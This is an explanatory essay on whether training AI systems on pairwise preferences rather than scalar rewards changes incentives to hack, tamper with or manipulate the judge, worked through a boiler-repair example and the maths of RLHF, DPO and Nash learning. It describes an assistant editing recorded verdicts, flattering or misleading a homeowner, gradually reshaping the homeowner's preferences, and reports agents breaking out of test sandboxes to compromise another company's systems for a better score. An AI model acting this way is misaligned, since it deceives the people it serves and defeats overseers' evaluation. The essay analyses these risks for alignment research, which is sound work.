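# Incentives to manipulate or tamper with the judge when AI systems are trained on preferences instead of rewards

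## Rewards, preference oracles and the ways a judge can be influenced

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system does something, its behaviour is evaluated, and the training algorithm makes well-evaluated behaviour more frequent. In the classical form, the evaluation is a number, called the reward, computed with a formula the designer wrote. No such formula exists for much of what people want from language models, because nobody can define a helpful answer in a line of code. Developers therefore turned to judgements by a person, or by another model standing in for a person. The judge reads two answers and picks the better one, and the algorithm uses these picks to train the system.

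Whether it is trained on rewards or preferences, a system may be able to get a better evaluation without doing better work. A cleaning robot that earns points for a clean floor can cover its dirt sensor, and an assistant that depends on a person's approval can flatter that person. Researchers disagree about how replacing numerical rewards with comparisons affects this problem. Some expect comparisons to weaken the incentive to interfere. Others think systems would have an incentive to influence the judge instead, and still others think the form of the feedback matters less than the causal path from an action to its evaluation.

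### Training on a reward

The system being trained is the policy π, which assigns a probability π(y | x) to each possible output y given an input x. For a language model, x is the prompt and y is the answer. A scalar reward r(x, y) is a number assigned to one output, and training changes the policy to raise the average reward. REINFORCE, one of the simplest algorithms, samples an answer, looks up its reward and adjusts the model's parameters to make that answer more probable, in proportion to the reward, and this calculation does not depend on how the reward was produced.

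Reward functions can cause trouble even when nobody tampers with them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) collects cases of agents that piled up intermediate rewards without ever reaching the goal, and of agents that left a game early to escape a penalty. Such behavior is usually called reward hacking, which means that the measured signal rises while the quality it stands for stalls or falls. Formula-based rewards are still widely used where a program can check the result, as in mathematics and coding, but they are of little help with medical advice or a condolence letter.

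### From comparisons to a score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) grew out of work that two groups published independently in 2011 on learning from statements of the form "this behaviour is better than that one". People find such statements easier to give than demonstrations, and they can compare performances they could not match themselves. Standard RLHF still uses a score, but derives it from these comparisons.

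Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, set out the usual sequence. Developers start from a model that has learned to imitate good answers, which becomes the reference policy, written μ here. They collect pairs of answers and record which one the judge chose. Then they fit a reward model, a network that assigns a score r(x, y) to any answer, on the assumption that the judge's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model:

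P(y ≻ y' | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y')), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The left side is the probability that the judge prefers y to y' for the prompt x. The right side depends only on the difference between two hidden scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, a gap of about 0.7 gives about 67 per cent, and a gap of about 2.2 gives about 90 per cent. Adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction, so the data cannot determine their absolute level. Fitting the model means choosing the scores that make the recorded verdicts most probable.

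The last stage is ordinary reinforcement learning on the fitted score, with a penalty for straying from the reference policy. The policy maximises the average of r(x, y) minus β times the KL divergence between π and μ, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The best policy has a closed form:

π*(y | x) ∝ μ(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β).

If one answer scores β higher than another, the odds of the policy choosing it over the other are e (about 2.7) times what they were under the reference policy. When β is small, small differences in score can therefore cause large differences in behaviour, even when those score differences come from the reward model's mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the problem as a mismatch between a true utility u, which nobody observes, and the learned score, which the policy is trained to increase.

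Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular shortcut, trains the policy directly on the recorded pairs, without a separate reward model. Its formula comes from substituting the closed form above into the Bradley–Terry model, so DPO still assumes a hidden score even though no network computes it. A method without a reward model can therefore still be reward-based in the sense that matters here.

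### Judges that no score describes

Some methods do not assume a hidden score. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) defines a general preference oracle, a judge that takes a prompt x and two answers, y and y', and prefers y with probability P(y ≻ y' | x). The only structural requirement is consistency when the answers are swapped, meaning that P(y ≻ y' | x) and P(y' ≻ y | x) add up to one. Bradley–Terry judges are a special case.

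The extra generality matters because a score forces preferences to be transitive. If A outscores B and B outscores C, then A must outscore C. Groups of perfectly consistent people can break this rule, as an example from Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, shows. Three people rank three answers:

| Person | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | A | B |
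| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | A | B | C |

If one of the three people is picked at random as the judge, A beats B with probability 2/3, because persons 1 and 3 prefer it. B beats C with the same probability because of persons 2 and 3, and C beats A with the same probability because of persons 1 and 2. No score can represent these preferences, since it would have to satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A). If the three pairs are equally common in the data, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives A, B and C the same score, so it predicts 50 per cent for every pair and loses all the information in the judgments.

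Model judges also give non-transitive verdicts. *ELSPR* (2025) cites findings that this was marked even in GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, when it acted as a pairwise judge. A more practical argument for dropping the score is that preference models can be more accurate. Ye and colleagues trained a Bradley–Terry reward model and a pairwise preference model from the same 8-billion-parameter base model and the same data. On a benchmark's reasoning questions, the preference model picked the right answer 94.8 per cent of the time, compared with 87.8 per cent for the reward model. Their results were close in the other categories.

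Without scores there is no highest score to aim for, so training needs another target. Munos and colleagues take theirs from game theory. Write P(π ≻ π') for the probability that an answer from policy π beats an answer from policy π', averaged over prompts. Their objective is

π* = arg max over π of min over π' of P(π ≻ π').

One method considers how each candidate policy does against its strongest rival, and chooses the candidate whose worst result is least bad. The solution is a Nash equilibrium of a game between two policies in which the judge decides the winner. Any policy ties with itself, so no candidate can guarantee winning more than half the time. By a classical theorem, some policy guarantees exactly half, which means no rival beats this Nash policy more than half the time. In the three-person example, always giving answer A loses to always giving answer C two times in three, but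 no policy beats choosing among the three answers at random more than half the time.

The two targets also respond differently to changes in who is judging. Munos and colleagues consider a population of three groups whose combined preferences form a cycle. If one group shrinks from a third of the population to 30 per cent and the other two grow equally, one answer gets a slightly higher fitted score than the rest, and a policy that maximises the score without a penalty always gives that answer. The Nash policy shifts only to a mix of the three answers in shares of 35, 35 and 30 per cent.

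Like RLHF, the practical version includes a penalty for leaving the reference policy. The quantity in the game becomes

P(π ≻ π') − τ KL(π, μ) + τ KL(π', μ),

so that each player pays for its own drift, at a rate τ. The penalty makes the equilibrium unique. It has a more down-to-earth purpose as well: developers usually have to learn the oracle from data, and a learned oracle is most accurate on answers resembling those it has seen. Ye and colleagues warn that a policy under heavy pressure to win will exploit the unreliable regions, and will then do worse by the true preferences while the learned ones favour it.

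How does a policy learn from this objective in practice? It generates an answer y, a rival policy generates y', and the judge compares them. The algorithm then raises or lowers the probability of y in proportion to

P(y ≻ y' | x) − 1/2 − τ log(π(y | x) / μ(y | x)).

If we ignore the penalty, a judge who favours y with probability 0.8 pushes y up with weight 0.3, and a judge who favours it with probability 0.3 pushes it down with weight 0.2. Munos and colleagues say that the preference signal serves as a reward here. Training therefore uses a number as a reward again, but this number measures the chance of beating a particular rival and changes when the rival changes, whereas a fitted score belongs to one answer on its own.

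### Three routes to a favourable verdict

Suppose a homeowner asks an assistant whether to repair or replace an old boiler. The assistant writes two drafts, the homeowner clicks on the one they prefer, and training uses the click. Draft A, which gives the better advice, recommends a repair, explains why and admits some doubt. Draft B recommends an expensive replacement. There are three different ways that training can still end up rewarding draft B.

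**Signal tampering** alters the verdict after the judge has given it, or interferes with the device that records it. The homeowner clicks on A, but the assistant can run commands on the same computer and changes the log entry to B. The homeowner still prefers A, so anyone who asked would discover the discrepancy. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) gives a partly real precedent: a bug in some versions of a Super Mario game lets a player run arbitrary code through a particular sequence of moves, and a capable agent could use it to set its own score. At the time, examples of this type were mostly speculative. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) recounts how OpenAI's agents, during internal evaluations in July 2026, broke out of their isolated environments and compromised part of another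 company's infrastructure, that of Hugging Face, in pursuit of a better evaluation score. This happened in a test rather than a training run, and breaking into a system is different from rewriting a verdict. Still, the incident makes it hard to assume that a capable agent will leave the scoring equipment alone just because it is outside the agent's task.

**Persuasion of the judge** means winning the judge's preference through features that do not make the output better. Draft B is long and confident, agrees with the hunch in the homeowner's question and quotes savings to the nearest pound. The homeowner sincerely prefers it, and the log records that preference correctly. A better-informed homeowner, or the same one with an afternoon to check the figures, would have chosen draft A. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) lists wordiness, an agreeable tone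 and sycophancy as features that commonly sway learned judges. Submitting an answer with a doctored test result is also persuasion, since the judge gives an honest verdict on misleading evidence.

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, reserve the word "persuasion" for influence that the other party is generally aware of, and treat covertness as one mark of manipulation. But covertness makes no difference to what training reinforces, so open and hidden flattery count equally if both win clicks.

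**Judge shifting** changes the judge so that later verdicts are more favourable. Over a winter of household questions, the assistant's answers keep suggesting that tradespeople overcharge and that an adviser who admits doubt does not know the job. By spring, the homeowner dislikes hedged advice on any subject and clicks on the more confident answers. Each click is sincere and accurately logged, so the change shows up only when the homeowner's verdicts are compared with those they would have given in the autumn. This route is the hardest of the three to detect because people's tastes also change for other reasons, often good ones.

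Early examples came from recommender systems. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) considers a system scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. Its designers intend it to raise its score by predicting better, but it can also do so by changing which users it has or what they like. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues more generally that training methods that treat preferences as fixed can implicitly reward a system for changing them in ways users may not want.

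The boundaries between these routes are not always sharp, and the literature draws them in different places. Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering, which is undue influence on the process that produces the reward, from "gaming" a reward function. But their term "feedback tampering" covers any such influence on how a reward function is trained or updated, so it includes both editing the log and some forms of judge shifting. Separating these two is useful because a tamper-proof log would prevent the edits but not the judge shifting.

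### People, frozen models and retrained models

So far the judge has been a person, but in large-scale training it is more often a model, because no group of people could compare millions of answers. Munos and colleagues suggest starting with a language model that is given two answers and asked which it prefers, then refining it on human comparisons. How open each of the three routes remains depends on the kind of judge.

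A frozen model stays fixed while the policy trains, so conversation cannot change its preferences. This rules out judge shifting, except through an attack on the stored model itself, which would be tampering. But the model's errors are fixed too. Formenti and colleagues distinguish the true human preference P* from the learned preference model that approximates it, and they use the term adversarial triplet for a prompt and two answers on which the model reverses a clear human preference. Optimisation moves towards the answers that the learned judge overvalues, so such errors do not average out. Formenti and colleagues stress that the danger is greatest when developers fit the judge once and do not update it.

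The obvious remedy is to retrain the judge on new comparisons as the policy changes. Munos and colleagues describe this cycle and argue that it suits pairwise judges better than reward models. A fitted score rates each answer against the other answers in the training data, so it goes out of date when the policy starts to write differently. An ideal pairwise judge doesn't depend on those other answers, so developers can keep it and add to it. But retraining also means that the judge learns from the policy's own outputs, which makes judge shifting possible in a way that it isn't with a frozen model.

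Retraining the judge does not reliably stop a policy from influencing it, either. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports experiments on clinical counselling and creative writing in which stylistic patterns that the reward model favoured spread to most of the policy's responses. Retraining the reward model on those patterns did not prevent the hacking. Its accuracy on the standard test set went from 78.48 to 78.61 per cent, so a developer who looked only at that figure would have seen almost no difference between the original and retrained models.

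### What counts as an incentive

It is easy to slip into describing all this as a matter of what the assistant wants. Nothing so strong is necessary. Carroll and colleagues define an incentive by the training process: there is an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour increases the reward, or reduces the loss, that the system receives in training. Extended to methods without a reward, the definition becomes this: training incentivises a behaviour if its updates, or the policy on which they converge, favour that behaviour. (The two can come apart, and some of the training methods that separate an action from its own evaluation depend on the difference.)

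In the boiler example, suppose the judge prefers a flattering draft to a plain one of equal quality 60 per cent of the time. Leaving aside the penalty, the update above pushes flattery up with weight 0.1 whenever the policy produces the flattering draft and the rival produces the plain one. When the drafts are the other way round, it pushes plainness down by the same amount. This small, consistent bias in the verdicts is enough to teach the assistant to flatter, without a plan or any understanding of the homeowner's vanity, provided that the policy sometimes produces flattering drafts for the updates to act on.

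An incentive in this sense does not guarantee the behaviour. Carroll and colleagues point out that training may fail to find it because there is too little data, the model is too weak or the optimisation gets stuck on a different solution. A language model can also learn manipulative habits by imitating human text, without being rewarded for them. So manipulative behaviour in an experiment does not by itself prove that the feedback caused it, and a model may behave well only because training has not yet found a form of manipulation that the feedback would reward.

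The period over which training counts consequences also matters, especially for judge shifting. The assistant's remarks about tradespeople in November bring it no benefit that month. If training credits each answer only for its own comparison, later clicks cannot directly reinforce those remarks, but they can if training adds up verdicts over a long conversation or many weeks. Carroll and colleagues make the same observation about recommender systems, which cannot addict anyone in a single step but may do so over many. Training also has little manipulation or tampering to reinforce when a system's outputs can hardly affect the judge or the log.

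For each of the three routes, the question is whether changing the feedback from scores to comparisons, with the same policy, judge and tasks, removes the incentive, weakens it, leaves it unchanged or strengthens it. This could mean either of two changes. The judge may stop giving marks out of ten and start choosing the better of two responses, as already happens in RLHF, or the training algorithm may stop converting those choices into a score, as in Nash learning. An argument about one change may not apply to the other, and an answer for persuasion may not hold for an assistant with write access to the log.

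## The view that comparisons weaken the incentive

People who favour comparisons usually begin with the difficulty of giving a good score. *Optimizing with comparisons*, an Arbital essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes a rater who must score a proposed action from 0 to 1. The rater often has no absolute sense of how good an option is, and wants to know what else the system could have done. It is also hard to give ratings that are consistent over time but sensitive enough to separate a good answer from a slightly better one. Asking which of two options is better avoids the problem. Christiano expected this to help most early in training, when all the outputs are poor.

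More recent work adapts this argument about accurate feedback into one about gaming the judge. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) train two language models against each other. The attacker rewords harmful and innocent requests to draw out the wrong response, while the defender tries to help with the innocent ones and answer the harmful ones with safe, related information. There is no ground truth for how unsafe a response is, and a judge model's scores are inconsistent across contexts. Paulus and colleagues argue that these weaknesses leave a scoring judge open to reward hacking, whereas a comparing judge only has to get the order right. They say that comparisons "potentially" reduce reward hacking, and although their own test favours the comparing judge, they do not expect this to hold everywhere.

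*PrefPO* (2026), which presents a method for improving prompts, similarly hypothesizes that better-calibrated feedback encourages cautious edits over aggressive rewrites. But the method also changes only the losing prompt in each round, which gives hacks fewer chances to build up, so the comparisons may not account for all of the reduction in hacking.

### Near-ties

A more mechanical reason comes from image generation. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, study models trained with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that samples several outputs for one prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The strength of the push is

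advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Scoring models often give similar images almost the same score. Suppose four images score 0.701, 0.702, 0.703 and 0.704. Dividing by the tiny standard deviation turns these scores into advantages of about −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3, the same advantages that scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 would produce. Wang and colleagues call this an "illusory advantage". Training then strongly reinforces differences of a thousandth, which may be only quirks of the scoring model. In their runs, training with one such model pushed the images towards over-saturated colour, and training with another pushed them towards unnatural darkness. *ReinDriveGen* (2026) gives the same diagnosis for generated driving videos.

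Wang and colleagues replace the score with a win rate. A preference model compares each image with every other image in the group, and an image's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. They argue that ranking two similar images is more reliable than scoring each one, and that win rates spread out between 0 and 1, whereas scores cluster.

Pref-GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which weakens the point about spread. If the judge ranks the four images consistently, their win rates are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and the advantages are again −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3. The comparing judge then helps only if it orders near-ties more accurately than the scoring judge does. A slight bias toward dark images can decide every close comparison, though it will not outweigh a clear difference in quality.

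### Offsets that cancel

Comparisons have a cleaner advantage when a policy can interfere with the scoring equipment. Suppose the household assistant finds a setting that adds a constant c to every score. Under the Bradley–Terry model,

σ((r + c) − (r' + c)) = σ(r − r').

An answer with a hidden score of 1 beats an answer with a score of 0 about 73 per cent of the time. Adding 3 to both scores doesn't change that percentage, so the software gains nothing by inflating every score by the same amount.

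In *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) argue that a training algorithm should treat two reward functions alike if the difference between them depends only on the prompt. Under such an algorithm, a judge who marks generously, or who is kinder about some topics than others, does no harm. Flattery can still do harm, because its bonus depends on the answer.

Comparisons give more protection against tampering when no score can represent the judge's preferences. Every win is another answer's loss, so the average win rate in a group is always 50 per cent, and tampering cannot make all the answers win at once.

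How much of this is peculiar to comparisons? Less than the formula suggests. On average, the simplest reinforcement learning update is the sum over all answers of r(y) ∇π(y), where ∇π(y) is the change in the model's parameters that makes answer y more probable. Adding c to every score adds c times the sum of ∇π(y), and that sum is zero, because probabilities always total one and cannot all rise together. Wu and colleagues show that subtracting the policy's average score leaves

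Σ over y and y' of (r(y) − r(y')) π(y') ∇π(y),

which contains nothing but differences. GRPO has the same protection: if someone adds 3 to every score in a group, the mean also rises by 3 and the advantages stay where they were.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), long the default algorithm for RLHF, is a partial exception. It subtracts a learned estimate of the expected score, and Wu and colleagues prove that equivalent reward functions can produce different updates even when the starting estimate is the same. If all scores suddenly rise, every answer is rated too highly until the estimate adjusts. This can make training unstable, but it doesn't favour any particular answer in a lasting way.

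The cancellation also requires the interference to reach both sides equally. That may fail when the judge compares two trajectories, meaning complete runs of actions that the agent has really carried out. Imagine an agent doing the same job twice, on two copies of a computer. In one run it does honest work worth 1. In the other its work is worth 0, but it also edits the evaluation software on that copy, which adds 3 to that run's score alone. If c and c' are the offsets in the two runs, the honest run wins with probability

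σ((r + c) − (r' + c')) = σ((r − r') + (c − c')).

The offsets now cancel only if they are equal.

| Interference | Honest score | Rival score | Chance that the honest run wins | Honest score minus the pair's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 73% | +0.5 |
| 3 added to both runs | 4 | 3 | 73% | +0.5 |
| 3 added to the rival only | 1 | 3 | 12% | −1 |

The honest run leads by 1 in quality, so any one-sided edit worth more than 1 makes the dishonest run the favourite. The last column shows that a scalar method that subtracts the average ignores the shared edit and reinforces the one-sided edit, just as training on the comparison would. Moving to comparisons therefore removes an incentive only where the old method rewarded shared inflation, for instance by measuring one run's raw score against those of earlier, untouched runs.

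### Gains that level off

A policy trained on comparisons gains little more from an extremely effective way of fooling the judge than from a moderately effective one. Adding 30 to a rival's score does hardly more damage than adding 3, which already does a lot, because a win probability cannot exceed 100 per cent. A lead of 1 in hidden score gives a 73 per cent win rate, a lead of 2 gives 88 per cent and a lead of 4.6 gives 99 per cent. Doubling the lead from 4.6 to 9.2 adds less than one percentage point, whereas it would double the advantage of a policy rewarded with the score itself.

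*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) builds this property into ordinary RLHF. The reward model still scores answers one at a time, but the policy's reward is σ(r − r_ref), where r is the score of its answer and r_ref is the score of an answer from the reference policy. This reward is the implied probability that the policy's answer beats the reference answer. Fu and colleagues argue that a reward should be bounded, and should rise quickly and then flatten, because very high scores tend to stop tracking quality and to destabilise PPO's learned value estimate. The effect was smaller with GRPO, which has no such estimate, and the method improved the best model from each run only a little. Both findings are easier to explain if the method steadies training than if it changes what training favours.

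Whether the remaining gain is negligible depends on β, the strength of the penalty for leaving the reference policy. By the closed form for RLHF, a reward between 0 and 1 can multiply an answer's odds by at most e^(1/β). At a realistic β, such as the 0.005 that Fu and colleagues use, that cap is e^200. Even raising an answer's win rate from 99 to 100 per cent multiplies its odds by e^(0.01/0.005), or about 7.

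Saturation also doesn't reverse the incentive to flatter. A flattering phrase that adds 0.4 to the hidden score raises the win rate from 50 to about 60 per cent in an even contest, and from 99 to about 99.3 per cent for a strong favourite, so the gain shrinks but stays positive. Nor does saturation favour good advice over flattery. Both add to the same hidden score, so an equal increase from either raises the win rate by the same amount, and real improvements to an answer that already wins earn just as little reward. *RRC* (2026) treats this as a defect, because a judge model's preferences discard real differences between responses when they are nearly certain. It proposes building the reward from rankings, which keep more of those differences. If persuasion helped to produce the ranking, this also restores the reward for persuasion.

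In *Rainbow Teaming*, Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) favour comparisons for nearly the opposite reason. Their program searches for prompts that make a language model respond unsafely, and stores the best one found for each combination of risk category and attack style. A judge model compares the responses to a new prompt and the stored one, and the program keeps the more effective prompt. Samvelyan and colleagues cite evidence that model judges agree with people more often when they compare answers than when they grade them one at a time. They think this matters especially during optimisation, when the search may start to hack its evaluator. They add that a search can reach the top of any fixed scale. If the stored prompt already scores 10 out of 10, no new prompt can score higher, but a judge comparing the two can still prefer the new one.

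The gains in Fu and colleagues' method level off because the rival, an answer from the reference policy, does not improve. Many preference methods instead use a rival that changes with the policy. Swamy (2024), for example, rewards an output by the share of the policy's other outputs that it beats. Once a flattering trick has spread through the policy, an answer that uses it is compared with others that use it too, so its win rate falls back to about 50 per cent. At that point the win rate is about 25 times as sensitive to a little more flattery as it is at 99 per cent. The same comparison therefore does not give a designer both gains that level off and room for the policy to keep improving.

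### A good answer beside a bad one

The remaining argument concerns what the judge gets to read. A homeowner who sees only the confident draft recommending a new boiler may accept it. Beside a draft that explains a cheap repair, the same recommendation invites an obvious question. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, express the intuition for mathematics: seeing a correct solution may stop a judge from being easily convinced by an incorrect one. (In their own preliminary test, the policy learned to fool the comparing judge faster than the scoring one.)

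Christiano's essay makes the related argument that if training settles at an equilibrium, the policy gives only answers that no alternative reliably outperforms. In an earlier scheme of Christiano's, a critic reviewed each action and made a counterproposal. Comparison achieves something similar more simply, since one learner can produce both options. But the judge decides which answer performs better, so an honest alternative can displace a manipulative answer only if the judge recognises it as better.

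Using one learner for both options has a further drawback, because the two answers tend to share their faults. If a fraction p of the policy's answers are sound and it samples the pair independently, a manipulative answer is compared with a sound one with probability p. That probability is 90 per cent when one answer in ten is manipulative, but falls to 10 per cent when nine in ten are. The protection is therefore strongest while a trick is rare, so much depends on whether the judge can reject it early. A developer could keep a stock of trusted answers for comparison, though someone would have to produce them and check that they were sound.

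The choice of opponent also affects rewards in a less dramatic way. *Think Before You Score* (2026) notes that comparing every pair in a group of G answers takes G(G − 1)/2 judgements. For 16 answers, that is 120 comparisons instead of 16 scores, or 240 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. Developers can save money by comparing each answer with only a few others, or with a single reference answer, but an answer's reward then depends on its opponents. A manipulative answer can do well because its opponents were weak. As a compromise, *Think Before You Score* uses comparisons to help train the judge and individual scores to train the policy.

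A bare comparison produces a winner even when both answers are bad. Paulus and colleagues had to deal with this when training their attacker, which could make the defender refuse an innocent request by rewriting it as a harmful one. Comparing two such rewrites would not reveal that both had changed the request's meaning. The judge model therefore first checks separately whether each rewrite keeps the original meaning. A faithful rewrite automatically beats an unfaithful one, and two unfaithful rewrites tie at 50 per cent.

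## The view that the incentive moves to the judge

Training on comparisons makes the winning kind of answer more common, whatever the judge's reason for choosing it. Researchers who doubt that comparisons solve the problem therefore argue that the training still pushes a policy towards a favourable verdict instead of a high score, which it can get by answering well or by manipulating or tampering with the judge.

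Munos and colleagues are more hopeful, and credit direct optimisation of preferences with "the potential to avoid reward hacking". They are partly right, because a policy that never uses a fitted score can't exploit errors in the fit, such as those caused by cyclic preferences. But the policy learns from the judge's verdicts with or without a fitted score, so the judge's own mistakes still affect it.

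The objective P(π ≻ π') is an average of the judge's verdicts and doesn't measure quality directly. A policy can raise that average by giving advice the judge recognises as better, or by sounding confident if the judge likes confidence. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) calls features like this confident tone distractors, because they are irrelevant to the criterion the judge is supposed to apply.

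Citation-like details can sway a model judge even when an answer's content stays the same. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) reports tests in which model judges compared two answers with the same content, one with citation-like details added. On one set of questions, GPT-5.5 chose the answer with the added details 85.8 per cent of the time, while a Claude model and a DeepSeek model chose it about half the time. Extra length did not account for the whole effect, and simply naming a source was among the most effective changes. The tests involved no training, but a policy trained on GPT-5.5's verdicts would have an incentive to name sources whether or not they supported the answer.

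### From feedback tampering to approval

The worry about tampering began with agents trained on rewards. Everitt and colleagues distinguish the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designer has in mind, from the observed reward, which the agent receives. A user who trains a reward function on feedback hopes that the two will eventually match. This depends on conditions, often unstated, such as the agent not interfering with the feedback. An agent tampers when it makes one of these conditions fail. In their hypothetical example, an agent is supposed to learn whether its user wants rocks or diamonds, but it gets more reward by rewriting its reward function and preventing the user from correcting it.

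*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) points out that human evaluators directly decide many rewards, so training reinforces outputs that persuade them. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) studies models that developers deliberately train to change people's beliefs, and traces their reward hacking to an objective that rewards the change without specifying how to achieve it. A preference objective has the same gap because it rewards a model for being preferred by the judge without specifying how.

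Most of this literature assumes a reward at some stage of training. *Institutional AI* (2026) extends the argument to all preference-based methods, including Constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers against written principles. It warns that a policy trained this way could learn to deceive the judge about whether it meets the principles. But its argument is still based on reward models trained on human approval.

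*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a case with no fitted score, in which each output's reward was its win rate within its group, as in Pref-GRPO. The policy showed severe reward hacking when the judge did not reason before giving its verdict. A policy trained with a reasoning judge performed well according to a stronger judge, though on one benchmark it did so through what the paper calls an adversarial strategy. Both results matched what the same researchers had found with scoring judges.

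### A misleading answer that wins 60 per cent of the time

In the boiler example, let M be the misleading draft that recommends an expensive replacement, and H the honest draft that recommends a repair. The homeowner prefers M to H 60 per cent of the time, but would prefer H 90 per cent of the time if they checked the figures.

Suppose the policy gives M with probability p and its rival gives M with probability q. Two identical drafts tie at 50 per cent, so the policy's win rate is

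P(π ≻ π') = 0.5 + 0.1(p − q).

Raising p increases the win rate whatever the rival does. A policy that always gives M has a win rate of at least 50 per cent, and any other policy loses to it, so the Nash policy is to give M every time. This would be true even if the judge preferred M only 51 per cent of the time, because two answers cannot form a cycle of preferences that would make a mixture attractive.

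In self-play, a common form of preference training, the rival is the policy itself, so p equals q and the win rate stays at 50 per cent throughout training. The table shows a policy that starts by giving M in one of every hundred answers.

| Share of answers that are M | Win rate of M | Win rate of H | Win rate in self-play | Win rate against the starting policy | The same, with an informed judge |
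|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 59.9% | 49.9% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 55.0% | 45.0% | 50% | 54.9% | 30.4% |
| 99% | 50.1% | 40.1% | 50% | 59.8% | 10.8% |

As M spreads, M's and H's win rates fall by the same amount. M's stays ten percentage points higher, so training continues to favor M.

The self-play win rate stays flat while the assistant goes from almost always honest to almost always misleading, so a developer who watches only that rate sees no change. Testing against a saved copy of the starting policy reveals a change, but it looks like progress. Only the informed judge detects the decline. Training on a fixed score would also mislead the developer, because the average score would rise as M took over. But the rise would at least show that something had changed.

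### Adding the penalty

Practical methods charge the policy for moving away from the reference policy μ. At the equilibrium, M's advantage in win rate exactly pays for the extra penalty:

0.1 = τ [log(π(M) / μ(M)) − log(π(H) / μ(H))].

Rearranging gives the odds of M against H:

π(M) / π(H) = (μ(M) / μ(H)) · exp(0.1 / τ).

If the reference policy gives M 1 per cent of the time, the odds of M start at 1 to 99. With τ = 0.1, the penalty lets those odds grow by a factor of e, or about 2.7, and M's share settles at about 3 per cent. With τ = 0.02, the factor is e^5, or about 148, and M's share reaches 60 per cent. M's final share also depends on the reference policy. If that policy gives M 20 per cent of the time, M's share settles at about 40 per cent with τ = 0.1.

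A strong penalty therefore keeps M rare despite the judge's bias, but it also holds back good changes of the same size, because an honest improvement that the judge prefers 60 per cent of the time gets exactly the same factor as M.

If a score is fitted to the same judge's preferences under the Bradley–Terry model, a 60 per cent preference becomes a score gap of log(0.6 / 0.4), or 0.405. Ordinary RLHF then multiplies the odds of M by exp(0.405 / β). With β = 0.1, M's share rises from 1 per cent to about 37 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for the Nash policy at τ = 0.1. The two penalties are on different scales, so this difference doesn't show that dropping the score made training much safer. The Nash method trades off drift against win probability, while RLHF trades it off against the hidden score. Setting β to 0.405 brings M's share back to 3 per cent.

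The Nash method and RLHF differ substantially when preferences are lopsided. With τ still at 0.1 and β at 0.405, if the judge prefers M 99 per cent of the time, the Nash method multiplies M's odds by about 130 and RLHF by more than 80,000. The Nash method's gains level off, as described earlier, which limits good and bad answers alike.

Without any penalty, the two methods agree on M. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) proves more generally that all objectives in a family based on win rates share the same best policy, whichever rivals the policy faces. The result assumes that the Bradley–Terry model holds and that the policy is free to produce any output.

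The same arithmetic applies to signal tampering, because training uses the recorded verdict. Suppose M includes a command that changes a quarter of its recorded losses to H into wins. M's recorded win rate rises to 70 per cent, its advantage doubles to 0.2, and at τ = 0.1 its share rises from about 3 to about 7 per cent.

### What a second answer adds

When a judge scores each answer separately, nothing in one answer can lower the score of another. Side by side, it can. Suppose draft M adds that some advisers will suggest a cheap repair, usually because they haven't priced the parts. M's own advice is no better for this, but the homeowner now reads H with suspicion. An extra term in the Bradley–Terry formula captures the effect:

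P(y ≻ y' | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y') + c(y, y')).

Here c(y, y') is the damage that y does to the judge's reading of y', minus any damage in the other direction. If H would otherwise win 60 per cent of the time, a remark worth 0.81 on this scale raises M's win rate from 40 to 60 per cent. The manipulation can be hard to detect in the data because, if M's remark harms every rival equally, a Bradley–Terry fit gives M a higher score, just as it would if M were better.

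Contrast also affects people. *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* reviews consumer research which finds that people's preferences between products can reverse when they see the products side by side instead of separately. The usual explanation is that some attributes are easy to judge alone, while others, nearly always quantities, mean little without a comparison. People also take longer over side-by-side judgements and rely less on feeling. That supports the hope that an honest answer helps the judge to see through a dishonest one, but the comparison also makes invented figures more useful. M's savings, given to the nearest pound, look like firmer evidence than H's rough range of costs, even if M made them up.

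Similar concerns apply to model judges. *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) argues that comparing responses directly makes it easy for a judge to prioritize superficial features such as length and an authoritative tone. Tripathi and colleagues likewise argue that comparison magnifies small stylistic differences. Their judges seldom declared a tie between responses matched for quality, although they usually gave those responses identical scores.

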